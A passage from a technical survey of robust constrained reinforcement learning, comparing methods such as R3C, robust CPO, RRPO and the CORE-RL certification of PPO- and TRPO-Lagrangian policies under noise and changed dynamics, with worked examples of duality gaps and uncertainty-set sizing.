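| Worst case used for | D4PG: reward | D4PG: excess cost | DMPO: reward | DMPO: excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
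| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Cost only (RC) | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both (R3C) | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Making only the reward robust hardly reduced the excess cost. R3C cut it by almost half and also obtained the most reward. However, the remaining excess was about as large as the limit, which was 0.1 or 0.115 in the tasks that Mankowitz and colleagues examine most closely.

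A softer version, which averaged the reward over the set instead of taking the worst case, did almost as well overall but performed poorly under the largest changes. R3C and RC could also be too cautious. On a walker with altered thighs, their costs were far below the limit.

During training, the altered simulators supply only single next states, not whole episodes, so the agent gets little experience of states that only an altered robot would reach. This weakness may explain some of the remaining violations.

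### A projection step for the worst kernel

Sun and colleagues object that this approach evaluates the policy in the worst case but updates it in the ordinary way, so an update isn't guaranteed to improve the worst case. In 2024 they extended PCPO, which first improves the reward and then projects the policy back to the limit. Each update of their method, robust constrained policy optimisation, has three steps.

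1. Two gradient searches look for the kernel that gives the current policy the least reward and the kernel that gives it the highest cost.
2. A trust-region step raises the reward, using episodes simulated under the first kernel.
3. A projection finds the nearest policy whose surrogate cost, estimated under the second kernel, is within the limit.

The new policy may have different worst kernels from the old one, and nobody can know them before choosing the policy. The method therefore keeps the old policy's kernels and relies on small steps. If the old policy meets the robust limit, the new one satisfies

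$$\max_{P\in\mathcal U}J_C^P(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\epsilon+\frac{M}{1-\gamma}\left(3L+\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma}\right)\sqrt{\frac\delta2},\qquad L=\frac{\sqrt{|\mathcal A|}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error of the kernel search, and $\epsilon_C$ plays the same role as $\epsilon$ does in CPO's bound. $M$ is the largest ratio between the policy's state distributions under different kernels in the set, and $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of actions. If the old policy exceeds the limit, the bound is looser.

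This bound is far weaker than CPO's. With two actions, $\gamma=0.99$, $\delta=0.01$ and $M=1$, it allows an excess of about 300,000, although the discounted cost cannot exceed 100 when the cost per step is at most 1. For a robot with continuous actions, $|\mathcal A|$ is infinite, so the bound provides no guarantee.

The experiments are more encouraging. In a gambling problem and on a slippery frozen lake, the robust method satisfied the constraint, while PCPO and a method that optimised only worst-case reward violated it. In a third small problem, all three methods satisfied it. Sun and colleagues also tested the point mass on the gather task with Gaussian noise in the environment. Their policy met the constraint and earned much more reward than CPO or PCPO. However, random noise is a mild test for a method designed for the worst case, and the gather task was the only one that used neural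 networks.

### Why the duality gap can open

Lagrangian methods rely on the zero duality gap. The gap is zero for a single kernel because one policy can reproduce the visiting frequencies of any mixture of two others. In the robust problem, a policy would have to match the mixture's cost under one kernel and its reward under another, and a policy that matches the cost may not match the reward.

The paper on rectified robust policy optimisation (RRPO) gives an example with two places, which one can picture as work and rest. Each step at work earns 1, and steps at rest earn nothing. At work, the agent can carry on or ask for a rest. A request succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75, and after one step of rest the agent returns to work. Suppose $\gamma=0.5$ and the expected discounted time at rest must be at least 0.1. (This is the same as charging a cost of 1 for each step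 at work, with a limit of 1.9.)

The worst case for reward is that requests succeed most often, and the worst case for rest is that they succeed least often. If the agent asks with probability $x$, then

$$\text{worst-case reward}=\frac{2}{1+0.375x},\qquad\text{worst-case rest}=\frac{0.25x}{1+0.125x}$$

To get enough rest, the agent must ask with probability at least 0.421. Its best reward is then 1.727.

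The dual problem gives a different answer. For any multiplier $\lambda$, the Lagrangian is highest only at $x=0$ or $x=1$. The best policy never asks when $\lambda$ is below about 2.45 and always asks when it is above. At 2.45 the two policies tie and the dual value is 1.755, which leaves a duality gap of about 0.027. The correct policy does not maximise the Lagrangian at any multiplier, whereas in the original two-action problem it tied with all other policies at the right multiplier.

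The shape of the trade-off explains the gap. If the required rest is $\rho$, the best worst-case reward is

$$\frac{3}{1+\rho}-1$$

which is a convex function of $\rho$. A zero gap needs a concave one.

The numbers printed in the paper require a rest time of 1, but no policy can guarantee more than 2/9, so the stated gap of 21/22 is invalid. The conclusion still holds, because the convex curve produces a gap for every $\rho$ between 0 and 2/9.

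The gap closes if the agent can choose at random, before each episode, how to behave throughout it. If it always asks in 45% of episodes and never asks in the others, it guarantees a rest time of 0.1 and a reward of 1.755. Zhang, Panaganti and colleagues proved in 2024 that strong duality holds more generally when the agent may draw a deterministic policy at random at the start of each round. The RRPO paper treats this as a different problem, because the usual definition allows random actions but doesn't let the agent remember an earlier random choice.

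### RRPO: training without a multiplier

RRPO avoids the dual problem. It tracks the best worst-case reward found so far, $d_0$, and allows a tolerance $\delta$. Each iteration estimates the worst-case reward and cost, then does one of three things.

1. If the cost is within $\delta$ of its limit and the reward within $\delta$ of $d_0$, it saves the policy and updates $d_0$.
2. If the cost is too high, it changes the policy to reduce the worst-case cost.
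3. If only the reward is too low, it changes the policy to raise the worst-case reward.

The main pseudocode shows no policy update in the first case. A working version presumably also takes a step towards higher reward, as its predecessor CRPO does whenever the constraints hold.

When the algorithm changes the policy, it multiplies each action's probability by an exponential of its estimated value and rescales the results to add up to 1:

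$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s)\propto\pi_t(a|s)\exp\left(\frac{\eta\,Q(s,a)}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

where $Q$ is the worst-case value of whichever quantity needs correcting, counted so that higher is better.

After $T$ iterations, the shortfall in reward and the violation of the limit are each at most a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ plus a constant multiple of $c$, the largest total variation distance between two kernels in the set. More training does not remove the second term. The authors added it after a discussion with readers exposed an error in their first version. In the full theorem, this term is $4\ell c/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\ell$ measures how strongly a change of kernel shifts the state distribution. At $\gamma=0.99$ and $\ell=1$, it exceeds 100, the largest possible discounted total, once $c$ exceeds 0.0025. The guarantee is therefore useful only when the kernels in the set are very similar,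 which is when robustness matters least. It also assumes that every policy visits every state with some minimum probability, even under its worst kernel.

In a small grid world, a short path to the target runs beside hazards and a longer one avoids them. The training environment was deterministic, but in the test each move had a 20% chance of slipping. CRPO, which ignores uncertainty, learned the short path, and RRPO learned the safer one. In a second task, a car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed of 0.06. When gravity rose by 20%, RRPO incurred much less constraint cost than CRPO.

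Neither RRPO nor CRPO uses a multiplier, so those two results show the benefit of robust evaluation. Only the half-cheetah test compares RRPO with a robust method that uses one. In that test, which limited energy use, RRPO earned more reward than the robust primal-dual method. A robust method without a constraint earned the most reward but broke the limit. This evidence comes from only one task with three training runs.

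### The case for keeping the multiplier

Robust Lagrangian methods can still be useful when the duality gap is positive. In the work-and-rest example, the gap is under 2% of the reward, and the RRPO paper acknowledges that a primal-dual algorithm may still converge to the best policy when there is a gap. R3C and RC both use a multiplier and reduced violations considerably.

In 2022, Wang, Miao and Zou developed a robust primal-dual algorithm that follows the gradient of the worst-case value. Earlier heuristic methods did not compute this gradient correctly. The algorithm's theory assumes strong duality and a finite number of states and actions. In 2023, Bossens proposed finding the single kernel that is worst for the whole Lagrangian, instead of separate kernels for reward and cost. For a given multiplier, the policy then no longer has to prepare for incompatible conditions at the same time,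 such as a headwind and a tailwind.

However, deploying the last policy is riskier than the gap suggests. In the work-and-rest example, a learner that solves the inner problem exactly ends up either never resting, which breaks the requirement completely, or always asking, which earns 1.455 instead of 1.727. Designers therefore have good reason to save several policies, as with ordinary Lagrangian methods, but here they need to test each one's worst-case cost.

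### CORE-RL: certifying a finished policy

The buyer of a trained policy may have no access to its network or training method. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) propose testing such policies as black boxes. They run 10,000 episodes for each noise setting and count an episode as a failure if the agent does not complete its task or if its total cost exceeds a budget. The task requirement ensures that a robot that falls over before it can do any harm does not pass.

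If $k$ of $N$ episodes fail, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound on the true failure probability:

$$\hat p_{\max}=B_{1-\delta'}(k+1,\,N-k)$$

where $B_{1-\delta'}$ is the $1-\delta'$ quantile of a beta distribution with these two parameters. The bound is valid for any sample size if the episodes are independent. Testing nine noise settings gives nine chances of a misleading result, so $\delta'$ is 0.1 divided by 9, which keeps the overall confidence at 90%. A policy passes a setting if the bound is at most 5%. With 10,000 episodes, it can fail about 450 times and still pass.

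GS and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian with the usual cost limit of 25 but tested them with a budget of 100 per episode. The table gives the share of failed episodes, with the share that exceeded the cost budget in brackets. The noise was Gaussian, scaled to 10% of the range of each sensor reading or action.

| Task | Noise | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
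| Point goal | None | 7.8% (2.0%) | 2.9% (2.1%) |
| Point goal | Actuator | 8.1% (2.3%) | 3.0% (2.1%) |
| Point goal | Sensor | 78.6% (16.6%) | 67.4% (15.2%) |
| Car goal | None | 13.7% (3.7%) | 4.6% (3.0%) |
| Car goal | Actuator | 14.0% (4.2%) | 4.4% (2.9%) |
| Car goal | Sensor | 90.0% (20.4%) | 83.4% (14.2%) |
| Ant velocity | None | 80.9% (79.7%) | 0.8% (0.0%) |
| Ant velocity | Actuator | 76.8% (0.1%) | 36.0% (0.0%) |
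| Ant velocity | Sensor | 64.1% (0.0%) | 92.0% (0.0%) |

Sensor noise did by far the most harm. Actuator noise hardly affected the point robot and the car, but it made the ant fail much more often under TRPO-Lagrangian. Without noise, TRPO-Lagrangian passed on the point robot and the ant and narrowly failed on the car, with a bound of 5.1%. PPO-Lagrangian failed on all three.

Under sensor noise, the ant failed to complete its task. With TRPO-Lagrangian, its average reward fell from 2,863 to −56 and its average cost from 30 to 2, so measuring only cost would have made the robot seem safer with the noise than without it.

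Sensor noise also removed much of the benefit of constrained training. Without noise, ordinary PPO exceeded the cost budget in 19.5% of the car's episodes, compared with 3.7% for PPO-Lagrangian. With the sensor noise in the table, the figures were 13.8% for PPO and 20.4% for PPO-Lagrangian. TRPO-Lagrangian still did better than ordinary TRPO, but by much less than without noise.

Changed dynamics harmed the car's performance much less. Across nine combinations of mass and friction, each altered by up to 25%, TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 4.6% to 5.3% of episodes and PPO-Lagrangian in 10.8% to 18.1%. When the dynamics varied randomly by up to 50% from one episode to the next, TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 5.3% of episodes. The text describes it as unreliable when actions are delayed, but the detailed results show failure rates of only 4.0% to 4.2% with delays of two or five steps. A mild change in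 the obstacle layout raised TRPO-Lagrangian's failure rate to 18.9% and PPO-Lagrangian's to 62.9%.

These results weaken the case for relying only on uncertainty sets of transition kernels. Sensor noise does not change the kernel, so a policy can meet its limit for every kernel in such a set and still fail when its sensor readings are slightly wrong.

GS and colleagues trained each algorithm only once per task, so the difference between PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian may partly be luck. The certificates depend heavily on the budget. Even without noise, TRPO-Lagrangian's average costs were around 29, slightly over the limit it trained with, and with a budget of 25 it would have failed in many more episodes.

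The accompanying bound on average reward is of little use for the point robot and the car. It assumes such a wide range of possible rewards that it subtracts 300 from every average, and the point robot's average was only about 22. An "adversarial" noise test barely affected these two robots, although random noise of a similar nominal size did great damage. The attack was therefore probably weak or on a smaller scale, so passing the test is poor evidence of safety against a real adversary.

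### Sets that are too large or too small

A larger uncertainty set protects the policy in more environments but usually lowers its reward in the nominal one. In the two-action problem, if the designer trains for accident probabilities of up to $q$ when going fast, the robust policy goes fast with probability $0.05/q$ and earns $0.4+0.03/q$.

| Largest accident probability in the set | Average reward | Accidents if the true probability is 0.1 | Accidents if it is 0.3 |
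|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.017 | 0.050 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 1.0 | 0.43 | 0.005 | 0.015 |

Most of the loss in reward comes from the first extension of the set. Extending it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the reward by 0.15, while extending it from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by only 0.03. If accidents are serious and the true range is unknown, a generous set may therefore be worth the lost reward here. That changes if a larger set leaves no policy within the limit, as in the example with wet roads and traffic.

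In practice, designers often set the size of the uncertainty set by hand. The RRPO experiments on the hill-climbing car tested five radii between 0.00001 and 0.001, and 0.0002 was chosen. Larger values made the policy too cautious, and smaller ones left it much like a policy trained without robustness. Mankowitz and colleagues defend choosing the set manually because engineers often know which parameters are likely to change. This works for a part that wears predictably, but it helps little against disturbances that nobody has thought of.

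Enlarging a set can also make accidents more likely. The sets in the table cover only accidents from going fast, so a larger one makes the policy go slowly more often. In fast traffic this raises the accident rate, just as a stricter limit does.
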